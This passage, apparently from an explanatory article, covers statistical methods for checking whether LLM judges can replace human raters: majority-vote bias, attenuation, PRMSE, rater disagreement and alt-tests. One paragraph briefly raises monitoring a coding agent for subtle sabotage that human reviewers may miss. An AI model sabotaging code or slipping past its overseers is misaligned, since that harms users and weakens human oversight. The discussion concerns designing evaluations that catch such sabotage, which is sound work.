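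A comparison can also be unfair to the judge if it scores each human against the majority of all three, because the human's own vote helps decide that majority. The human disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite label. If each rater is independently right 90% of the time, this happens 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), so the human scores 91%, while an equally accurate judge scores 88%. The judge would need an error rate of about 6.6% to match the human's score. With seven raters, the human's advantage shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points.

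The simplest fair comparison uses single humans throughout. Researchers measure how often the judge agrees with each human and how often the humans agree with each other, then average each set separately. If they want to use the majority opinion as the reference, they have to leave the human they are scoring out of that majority.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) compared a jury of ten language models with seven Stanford physicians. Both groups checked whether 60 machine-written hospital discharge summaries contained three key facts each, and the jury decided by majority vote. The researchers measured the jury's agreement with the majority of all seven physicians, and each physician's agreement with the majority of the other six. For summaries from one of two systems, the jury's kappa was 0.81 and the physicians' average was 0.67. For the second system's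 summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the physicians' average.

The references still differ slightly, because the jury was compared with a majority of seven physicians and each physician with a majority of six. But in the 10% model, this difference changes agreement by only about half a percentage point, so it can hardly explain a gap of 0.14 in kappa. Sampling error might explain the gap, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.29. The results therefore support the claim that the jury is about as good as one physician, but not that it is better. They don't extend to the jury's individual models, because each agreed with the physicians substantially less than the full jury did.

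Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, extend the fair comparison to panels. They set aside some human labels as the reference, combine others into panels of different sizes, and score the judge and the panels against the reference. The judge's "rater equivalence" is the size of the smallest panel that beats it. If each human errs 10% of the time and the reference is one other human's labels, a single human scores 82%, a panel of three 88% and a panel of five 89%, so a judge that scores 86% beats one human but not a panel of three.

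### The judge that fell from 0.83 to 0.51

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of medical summaries, choosing one summary or a tie for each pair. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues reports that GPT-4 matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51%.

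All four experts agreed only 19.2% of the time. This makes 0.83 much less impressive, because it is easier to match at least one expert when they disagree. A program that chose at random among the three verdicts would match a unanimous panel a third of the time. It would match at least one expert two thirds of the time when the experts gave two different verdicts, and always when they gave all three. If the panel was unanimous on 19.2% of pairs, random choice would score at least 60%.

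The lower figure is also hard to interpret on its own. Four experts choosing among three verdicts can split 2-2 or 2-1-1, so some pairs have no majority. The score depends on whether researchers drop these pairs or count them as ties or errors. To tell whether 0.51 is poor, we would need each expert's agreement with the majority of the other three, calculated in the same way.

The judges in Li and colleagues' review are also hard to rank because they were scored against different references. A judge that scores 0.85 against a careful panel may be worse than one that scores 0.80 against a single hurried expert.

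### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

If human–human agreement isn't the ceiling, researchers can try to estimate the real ceiling from how much annotators disagree on each item. This is difficult with only a few annotators. In the 10% model, three humans are unanimous on 73% of answers, so those answers seem impossible to get wrong. On the other 27%, one label in three is in the minority. The average share of minority labels is therefore 9%, although the true error rate is 10%. The comparison that counted a human's own vote towards the majority also gave 9%, because in both cases each label is compared with a majority it helped to form.

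*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how large the problem can be with many categories. The study used a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text to estimate what share of an emotion classifier's errors no classifier could have avoided. The estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the method. The lowest implies that most of the errors were avoidable, and the highest is impossible because it implies that the classifier made fewer errors than the best possible classifier would.

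Inoshita therefore splits each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. The only claim about this classifier that passed every check was that at least about 33% of its errors were unavoidable. That share may include legitimate differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

### Correlations with noisy scores

When raters give scores instead of labels, their errors pull down the correlation between judge and human. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

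observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(judge's reliability × human's reliability)

A response's true score is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of comparable raters. Reliability here is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from differences in true scores. If human raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' scores equals the reliability of a single rater.

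Suppose that this correlation is 0.64. A perfect judge has a reliability of 1, so its correlation with one rater is √0.64 = 0.80. Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three raters, this is 1.92 / 2.28 = 0.84. The perfect judge's correlation with their average is therefore √0.84, or about 0.92.

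As with a majority vote, it is unfair to compare a judge with the average of several raters when humans are compared only with each other. A single human has a correlation of 0.80 with the true scores, and the average of three humans has a correlation of 0.92. A worse judge, with a correlation of only 0.70, would still have a correlation of 0.64 with that average (0.70 × 0.92), so it would appear to match human–human agreement. A fourth human would have a correlation of 0.73 with the same average.

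We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a judge's correlation with the true scores. If the judge has a correlation of 0.60 with one rater whose reliability is 0.64, the estimate is 0.60 / √0.64 = 0.75. This corrects only for the rater's noise. Also correcting for the judge's inconsistency would estimate the correlation we could get by averaging many runs, which is misleading if users will run the judge once.

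*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) shows how attenuation affects a realistic set of scores. The researchers simulated true scores for 10,000 test responses, then added random errors to create 200 human raters and 25 automated systems. The table compares the systems with a group of raters whose average correlation with each other was 0.65. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true scores, so a system with an R² of 0 is no more accurate than giving every response the average score.

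| Quality of system | R² with true scores | Correlation with true scores | Correlation with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| **Low** | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| **Medium** | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| **High** | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| **Perfect** | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The poor systems' correlation with human raters was only 0.08 below the correlation between humans, although their scores were no more accurate than giving every item the same score. The low-quality systems nearly matched the human–human correlation, and the rest exceeded it. A developer who stopped improving a system when its correlation reached 0.65 would have missed most of the possible improvement.

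Subtracting human–human correlation from the judge's correlation with humans doesn't correct for unreliable raters. Loukina and colleagues compared one high-quality system with the average of two raters, using pairs from groups with different levels of agreement. The system's correlation exceeded human–human correlation by about 0.05 with the most reliable raters and 0.30 with the least reliable. The system's scores were the same each time, so the larger gap came entirely from less reliable human scores. When different systems had different raters, this method ranked some perfect systems below medium ones.

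### PRMSE

Researchers in educational testing developed a measure that estimates how well a system predicts the true scores, even though nobody can observe them. It is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

PRMSE is R² calculated with true scores instead of the scores humans gave. A PRMSE of 1 means the system predicts the true scores perfectly.

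RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to automated scoring software, explains that the calculation requires at least some responses with two human scores. The difference between the two scores shows how noisy the raters are. Suppose two humans score every response, the variance of one human's scores is 1.00, and the average squared difference between their scores is 0.72.

1. Both humans contribute equally to that difference, so the error variance of one human is 0.72 / 2 = 0.36.
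2. The variance of the true scores is what remains, 1.00 − 0.36 = 0.64.
3. The judge's mean squared error against the average of the two humans is, say, 0.34. That average has an error variance of 0.36 / 2 = 0.18, so the judge's mean squared error against the true scores is 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.75.

Without the correction, R² would be 0.59 against the average of the two humans and 0.48 against one human.

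One human rater has a PRMSE of 0.44 (1 − 0.36 / 0.64), and the average of two has 0.72. The judge therefore seems slightly better than two raters, but part of its lead may come from avoiding extreme scores, which reduces squared error when scores are noisy. If we moved the human scores towards the mean score by the amount that minimizes squared error, one rater would reach 0.64 and two would reach 0.78, which would put the judge between one rater and two.

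In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, one system's R² against the average human score ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to its R² of 0.80 against the true scores. PRMSE is therefore most useful for comparing systems that different people have rated. It can't change the ranking of systems evaluated against the same human scores, because it makes the same correction to each.

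The method needs a lot of data. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two human scores each, or perhaps 500 if the correlation between humans is above 0.65. With 100 such responses and unreliable raters, some estimates were around 1.6, which is impossible and shows that the sample is too small. Many judge studies use far fewer responses than recommended. The study behind the UW Health tool used 40 summaries, although seven physicians scored each one, which gives more information about rater error than two scores would.

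Casabianca and colleagues (2023), who studied PRMSE in an English proficiency test, found no widely accepted value at which an automated scoring model becomes good enough to use. PRMSE also doesn't measure validity. If the raters all give long essays too many points, those extra points are part of the "true" score, and a judge that ignores length will have a lower PRMSE.

### What every correction assumes

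All these calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent of the humans' errors. With that assumption, the agreement formula for two categories gives the judge's accuracy:

a = (agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge's errors are independent of the humans' errors. If humans are right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with them 86% of the time, the judge is right (0.86 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 95% of the time. In this case, agreement understates the judge's accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly treats a model's accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on its accuracy against the truth.

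Without independence, we can infer much less from the same figures. The human is wrong on ten of 100 answers, and the judge and human disagree on 14. If the judge is right on all ten of the human's mistakes, those account for ten of the disagreements, and the judge is wrong only on the other four. If it makes the same ten mistakes, it is also wrong on all 14 disagreements, for a total of 24 errors. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, so the 86% agreement rate is no longer a lower bound on accuracy.

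Resnick and colleagues give a similar example in which a judge agrees with 90% of human labels that are 90% accurate. The judge could be perfect, or it could be right only 80% of the time. They argue that assuming the judge's errors are independent of the humans' is generally unsafe, although automated classifiers may use different features from people. More human labels of the same kind don't determine how accurate the judge is, because they don't show which mistakes it shares with the humans.

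On MT-Bench, excluding ties, humans agreed with each other 81% of the time and with GPT-4 85% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and all errors were independent, these figures would imply that each human was right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94% of the time. But if GPT-4 and the human raters were both swayed by, say, a confident tone, GPT-4 could be less accurate than the humans and still produce the same figures.

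A majority vote cancels out human errors only if the errors are also independent. If 60% of people would miss a fault, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71% of the time. On such items, adding raters makes the reference less accurate, and a judge that detects the fault agrees with the majority less often as the panel grows.

Researchers can check for shared errors by establishing the right answer for a random sample of items. The sample has to include items on which the judge and the humans agreed. Checking only the disagreements takes less work and can show who was right in those cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that both made.

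## What if human raters disagree and none is wrong?

Suppose 100 people read a comment, and 60 call it toxic while 40 don't. Neither group has to be wrong, because people can reasonably differ about whether a comment is toxic or an answer is helpful. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that toxicity ratings were correlated with people's own experience of harassment, their membership of groups that harassers often target, and their attitudes to filtering online discussion. So at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, and a majority label discards that information.

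Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 40 don't. A judge that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen raters agree with each other 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The judge therefore agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other, although it never gives the answer that 40 of them chose. A judge that said "toxic" at random 60% of the time, matching the raters' split, would also agree with a randomly chosen rater 52% of the time.

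A judge that makes fewer random mistakes than the humans has the same advantage, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether a judge is correcting mistakes or ignoring a legitimate minority.

Average agreement also doesn't show whom the judge disagrees with. Suppose a judge always gives the majority view, and 40% of people disagree with that view on each comment. The judge's average agreement is 60% whether or not the dissenters are the same people each time. If they keep changing, it agrees with each person about 60% of the time, but if they are always the same, it always agrees with 60% of people and never with the other 40%.

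### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues choose a reference by asking whether each item has an objectively right answer, and whether a mistake on a borderline item matters as much as a mistake on a clear one. A missed tumour does the patient the same harm however hard it was to see. But a hospital may face greater liability for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have.

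| Is there a right answer? | Do clear and borderline mistakes cost the same? | How to score the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **No** | Either | Against one rater at a time, then average |
| **Yes** | No | The same, as a practical choice |
| **Yes** | Yes, and the right answers are available | Against the right answers |
| **Yes** | Yes, but the right answers are not available | No method has a theoretical justification |

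If there is no right answer, Resnick and colleagues value a verdict by the share of people who agree with it, so calling the 60/40 comment toxic is worth 0.6. The judge's average agreement with single raters estimates this value correctly, but its agreement with a majority vote does not. If a judge called every such comment toxic, its agreement with the majority vote would approach 100% as the panel grew, because larger panels identify the more common view more reliably. The majority vote still wouldn't show how many people hold that view. Extra raters are useful, though, because averaging the judge's agreement with each of them gives a more precise estimate.

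Scoring against the majority can also rank the wrong judge first. Suppose 90% of people share the majority view on 50 clear comments, and 60% share it on 50 contested ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority answers on clear comments** | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| **Majority answers on contested comments** | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| **Agreement with the majority** | 80% | 85% |
| **Average agreement with individuals** | 71% | 66% |

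Judge B matches the majority more often, but it gets ten clear comments wrong, and 90% of people disagree with each of those verdicts. Two people agree on 67% of these comments, so judge A agrees with individuals more often than another person would, and judge B slightly less often. Even a judge that always gave the majority answer would agree with individuals only 75% of the time.

Single-rater scoring still doesn't reward a judge for representing the minority, because "toxic" remains the best single answer for a comment that 60% of raters call toxic. If the judge can instead state a probability, its average squared error is 0.24 when it puts the chance that a person will say "toxic" at 60%, compared with 0.40 when it says 100%. Cross-entropy, which Resnick and colleagues use for judges that give probabilities, also gives the best expected score to a judge that states the true share.

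Their model treats labels as anonymous, so it can't show whether the same people are outvoted every time. They therefore stress that raters should represent the people the judge's decisions affect, and they cite work that computes separate scores for groups whose views differ systematically.

### The case with no justified method

If an objective truth exists, all mistakes count equally and nobody has the right answers, no finite panel is guaranteed to give a judge the score it would get against the truth. A larger panel can even do worse than one rater. Suppose judge X catches 45 faults that judge Y misses, but is otherwise identical to Y. Each rater has a 90% chance of noticing each of ten of these faults, but only a 40% chance for each of the other 35. Against a single rater, X would match 23 of the 45 labels on average and Y would match 22. Against a majority of three, Y would lead by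 about 23 to 22, because voting makes the reference even less likely to include the subtle faults. With 50 subtle faults instead of 35, Y would lead against a single rater too.

Resnick and colleagues consider this case uncommon, because unobservable truths usually concern subjective concepts and obvious errors usually do more harm. Their reasoning applies less well to an overseer that checks whether a coding agent has sabotaged a program. Sabotage is a matter of fact, and human reviewers may miss subtle sabotage, which can do as much damage as crude sabotage. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting the sabotage themselves, although planted cases may be easier to find than real ones.

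### When one rater would accept two answers

A single rater may also think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable, but has to choose one if the form allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this forced choice and contrast it with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

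In the following example, human raters who accept both answers choose "not toxic" three times out of four. Judge C accepts the same answers as the humans over many runs, but chooses "toxic" three times out of four when it accepts both. Judge D never accepts both answers.

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Chooses "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
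| **Human raters** | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| **Judge C** | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| **Judge D** | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The forced choices make judge D look identical to the human raters and judge C look wrong. But if a platform wants to hide comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, judge C leads to the right decision and judge D to the wrong one.

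Guerdan and colleagues separate this ambiguity from carelessness. In their model, each rater has a stable set of answers that they would accept after careful reading. A lapse of attention can change the set that they record, and forced choice then reduces the recorded set to one answer:

forced-choice shares = F × E × stable-set shares

The matrix E contains the probabilities that a rater records each response set given their stable set, and F contains the probabilities that they choose each answer given the set they recorded. If a tenth of the people who accept only "toxic" misread the comment and record only "not toxic", the share of forced "toxic" labels falls from 40% to 37%. Someone who sees only the 37% cannot separate the effects of error and ambiguity. Even if nobody makes errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only when the form has an option for each set, such as "maybe"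 for raters who accept both answers.

In simulations, rater error usually had less effect than forced choice on which judge was selected. Errors distorted the reference in the same way for every judge, but forced choice affected humans and judges differently. This result depends partly on assuming that all raters have the same error rates and that judges make no such errors. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the agreement measure. One rating per item on a form with an option for every response set worked as well as three ratings per item on an ambiguous form.

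### The Civil Comments experiment

Guerdan and colleagues then tested five models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They measured how often each judge led to the same decision as the human raters, where the decision was to suppress a comment if at least half of raters would accept the label "toxic" and to allow it otherwise.

The dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows the results of selecting a judge by its agreement with majority labels, which is the usual method, and by its squared error on response sets.

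| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Same decisions: judge chosen by majority labels | Same decisions: judge chosen by response sets | Same decisions: best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| **0.1** | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| **0.2** | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| **0.3** | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| **0.4** | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The usual method always chose Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the assumed chance was 0.3, Claude would have made the same decision as the raters 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The paper's headline result, that the usual method chose a judge 34% worse than the best one, comes from this gap. But when the assumed chance was 0.2 or less, the usual method chose the best judge and the response-set method did worse, sometimes much worse.

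Mistral Small's share of matching decisions rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed chance increased. A judge that called every comment toxic would show the same rise, because more comments count as toxic as the assumed chance goes up. Mistral Small's win may therefore be weak evidence that it can tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones. To find out which assumption is right, researchers would have to ask some raters for response sets.

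The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. This is better evidence than a single dataset would give, but 31% is the largest loss, not the typical one.

### Separating clear items from disputed ones

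An overall agreement figure can also hide a judge's mistakes on items that nobody disputes. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet as a judge on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Five people had labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers grouped the pairs by how many people chose the majority label, and compared that label with the judge's most common answer.

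| Human labels | Share of items | Alpha between humans | Alpha between judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All items** | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| **All five agree** | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| **Four agree** | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| **Three or fewer agree** | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge gave a different answer on 11% of the items where all five people agreed, and on 20% of such items in SNLI, a similar dataset. Yet over all items, it seems slightly better than the humans. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels make judges falsely appear to approximate the majority.

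Alpha between humans is 1.00 in the second row because those items were selected for unanimous agreement, and it is low in the last row because those items were selected for disagreement. A sixth person would probably not have matched all the unanimous labels either. The judge also appears to do better than humans on disputed items partly because it is compared with the majority label, while humans are compared with each other. On the most disputed items, 60% of individual human labels matched the majority, almost the same as the judge's 61%.

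The judge's figures are more informative. An 11% error rate on items that seem clear is worth investigating, whatever the humans' alpha is. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with different levels of human agreement. This requires enough items in each group. In MT-Bench comparisons between Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, for example, GPT-4 matched the majority on 57% of unanimous comparisons and 76% of disputed ones, but there were only 14 unanimous comparisons and 21 disputed ones.

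### Comparing distributions of labels

When disagreement is legitimate, we can compare the whole spread of human labels with the spread of the judge's labels. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

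where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over all labels. If people split 60/40 and the judge always gives the majority answer, M is 80/20 and the divergence is 0.24. If the judge's answers also split 60/40, it is 0. The measure thus favours the judge that reproduces the split, while simple agreement favours the one that ignores it.

Most datasets have too few labels per item to estimate these distributions well. With five raters, the standard error of a 60% share is about 22 percentage points. Elangovan and colleagues therefore group items by their median human score or most common human label. They pool the labels within each group, calculate the divergence between the human and judge labels, and average the results, weighted by group size.

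Pooling can hide serious mistakes. Suppose that people unanimously call half the comments in a group toxic, and that 60% of them call each of the other comments toxic. Their pooled labels are 80% "toxic". A judge that says "toxic" 60% of the time on the unanimous comments and always on the contested ones also reaches 80%, so its divergence is 0 even though it has swapped the rates for the two kinds of comment. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can miss discrepancies on individual items, so they recommend reporting the measure alongside results for items with high human agreement.

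They also plot the pooled labels, which can reveal problems that a coefficient doesn't. When Mistral Large scored the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, its alpha with the median human score was 0.49, not far below the 0.55 between humans. The plot showed that the model almost never gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median human score of 5.

### When an organisation wants one answer

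A company that moderates comments may reply that it wants raters to apply its written policy, not give their own opinions. Its users expect similar posts to get similar treatment, and a moderator who dislikes a rule still has to apply it. Some automated judges are built to apply a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, takes an organisation's own policy as input, according to *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025).

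Resnick and colleagues accept that a policy can define a right answer for every post. Disagreement about whether a post is "dehumanizing" then shows only that the post is hard to judge. I think this is a good reason to want a single answer, but a careful decision by the people responsible for the policy, with reasons that others can check, is a better reference than a majority vote of ordinary raters. If those people still disagree after discussing a post, the policy probably doesn't settle the question, and somebody has to decide whose interpretation counts.

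Choosing whose views a model should reflect can change many of its decisions. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes a system called jury learning that lets moderators make this choice. Using it changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. A single official answer can also depend on technical choices that the policy doesn't mention. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that changing one element of a judge's design, such as its prompt or rating scale, shifted its bias by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 28% of cases for toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment.

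An organisation can also take a single action even when people disagree. It could remove a post when at least half of the relevant people would call it toxic, or it could require three quarters. A comment that 60% would call toxic would be removed under the first rule but not the second. Majority labels set the cutoff at one half by default, and a judge validated only against them may not work at any other cutoff.

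## How can one test whether a model can replace a human rater?

To show that a judge can replace a human rater, researchers have to decide how much worse than the human it may be, and then show that the true gap is smaller than that. Finding no significant difference between them isn't enough, because a small study can miss a large difference. The fewer items researchers label, the more likely a poor judge is to go undetected.

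*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether each reply broke a given rule. To check the judge, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people per reply. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the two people labelling each reply agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

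The 180 comparisons are not independent, because each of the judge's verdicts counts twice. But with only two possible labels, we can work out how the 90 replies divided. The two people disagreed on ten replies, and the judge's label had to match exactly one of theirs each time. That accounts for ten of its 24 disagreements with people. The other 14 must come from seven replies on which it disagreed with both people. All three agreed on the remaining 73.

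From these counts, the judge's agreement with people was 2.2 percentage points lower than agreement between people, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 points lower to 4.5 points higher. The judge's kappa could be anywhere from about 0.19 lower to 0.10 higher. The data are therefore compatible with a judge that is slightly better than a person or clearly worse.

If the judge were interchangeable with the people, it would be the odd one out on about a third of the replies that split the three raters. In the first study, it was the odd one out on seven of 17. In a second study, on 180 new replies, its kappa with people was 0.65, compared with 0.73 between people, and the percentages imply that it was the odd one out on 20 of 44 such replies. The total for both studies is 27 of 61, or 44%. An interchangeable judge would have a share this high only about one time in 20, so this judge is probably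 somewhat worse than a person.

The average also hides differences between rules. In the second study, the judge agreed with people on 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal details, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (95%). On comparisons about flattery, the judge agreed with people only 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. These figures are rough because each rule had only 20 replies, but a judge can be a good substitute for human raters on one rule and a poor one on another.

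### Non-inferiority, equivalence and the margin

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the judge is worse than human raters by at least a fixed amount, called the margin. The judge passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. An equivalence test also requires that the judge not outperform the humans by more than the margin, so researchers run two one-sided tests, one for each limit.

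Small samples now count against the judge, because they can't rule out large deficits. In the first EUDAIMONIA study, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level rules out only deficits of more than 7.8 points, so the judge would pass with a margin of ten points and fail with a margin of five. Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose the result. With a margin of five points, even a judge that was interchangeable with people would need roughly 250 replies to have an 80% chance of passing.

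A non-inferiority test suits most decisions about replacing human raters, since few people would object to a judge that is better than the raters. An equivalence test is better when human disagreement is itself of interest. A judge that always gives the majority view can raise agreement within a panel while hiding the minority view, and an equivalence test can reject it for that reason.

### The alternative annotator test

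Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, as a yes-or-no procedure for replacing human raters. It requires at least three raters, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. For categorical labels, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
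2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's rate, and test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests so that at most 5% of the judge's wins are expected to be false.
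5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The judge can "win" here even when it does worse than the rater. If the rater matches the other raters more closely on 25% of items, the judge does so on 10%, and the two tie on the rest, the judge is 15 percentage points behind. With ε set at 0.2, it still wins if there are enough items.

Calderon and colleagues also propose a score for comparing judges, the average advantage probability. This is the judge's rate from step 2, averaged over the raters, and it too counts ties as wins. A judge that ties with the raters on 80% of items and loses on the other 20% scores 0.80, although it never does better than a person. A judge that ties on 60%, wins on 20% and loses on 20% also scores 0.80, but it is as good as the raters. The test separates these two judges because it compares the judge's rate with the rater's, which is 1.00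 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

The advantage probability alone doesn't show whether a judge passed. On a dataset of picture descriptions, Gemini 1.5 Flash passed with an advantage probability of 0.61 and an ε of 0.1. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o failed with 0.77, despite a more lenient ε of 0.2. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench when prompted without examples, although GPT-4 had seemed to match human agreement in the original MT-Bench study. Each rater had labelled only about 82 comparisons on average, so these failures may reflect a lack of data as well as worse judging.

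The researcher who runs the test chooses ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves the most money and experts' labels are more reliable. I find the cost argument unconvincing for high-stakes work, because it gives the largest allowance to judges that replace doctors, and those judges' mistakes may be the most harmful. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to choose a different value, but their suggested values don't account for them.

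The choice of ε largely determines whether a model passes. In a test of four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05.

Another weakness is that a judge needs to beat only half of the raters. With four raters, it can pass by beating the two most careless ones, however badly it compares with the other two. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could recruit weak raters to help a judge pass. They recommend reporting agreement between the raters, and using a smaller ε and more items when that agreement is low.

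The test can also reward a judge for using the most common label. In one set of summaries, human raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave that score nearly as often, and the only one that passed on consistency. Its advantage probability was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the others. Yet across all four qualities scored, its correlation with the human raters was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when one label dominates like this.

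### AltRA-Test

The alt-test needs the same people to label many of the same items, but in crowdsourced datasets each person may label only a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that doesn't require knowing who gave which label. The group includes the three researchers who proposed the alt-test.

The AltRA-Test uses a bootstrap, which means that it repeatedly resamples the data to see how much a result varies. Each round draws a new sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each item. It then makes a second, mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement in both panels, and the judge may lower it by no more than

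margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56. The margin is recalculated in each round, and the judge passes if the mixed panels clear the resulting threshold in at least 95% of rounds.

The allowance for the judge's own labels is larger than 10%, because replacing one label in a panel of three changes only two of the three pairs of labels. If the judge and the humans use each label equally often, disagreement between judge and human can therefore be up to 15% greater than disagreement between humans. The judge in EUDAIMONIA would exceed that limit. Measured as 1 minus kappa, its disagreement with people was 21% greater than people's disagreement with each other in the first study and 30% greater in the second. The full test couldn't be run on those data because it needs at least three human labels per item.

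Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the true labels and how often each annotator guessed. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that guessed less often than the humans and about 1% of those that guessed more often. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. But the judges' guessing rates always differed from the humans' by at least ten percentage points, so we know less about how the test treats judges that are only slightly worse. The test also needs more data when there are only two labels. With two labels instead of four, it accepted 82% of the better judges at 200 items.

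### What passed on real data

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. When prompted to reason first, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). The number rose to 95 when each judge could use its best prompting method, but this comparison favors the judges because each gets several attempts on the same data.

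Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the dataset. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed when rating how lonely a writer seemed, where human alpha was 0.90. Adding the judge raised agreement within the panel in 49 of the 71 passes. In another 12, agreement fell, but by less than the margin.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, also has true labels. People had sorted its small photographs into ten categories with an average accuracy of 94%. The researchers tested 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that passing can correlate with accuracy, but most of the rejections were easy. In 33 of the 45 combinations, replacing one human label lowered alpha from 0.88 to 0.84 or less, far beyond the margin of about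 0.01. Only the other 12 were difficult cases. People also rarely get these photographs wrong, so the result may not hold for tasks where the model and the humans make the same mistakes.

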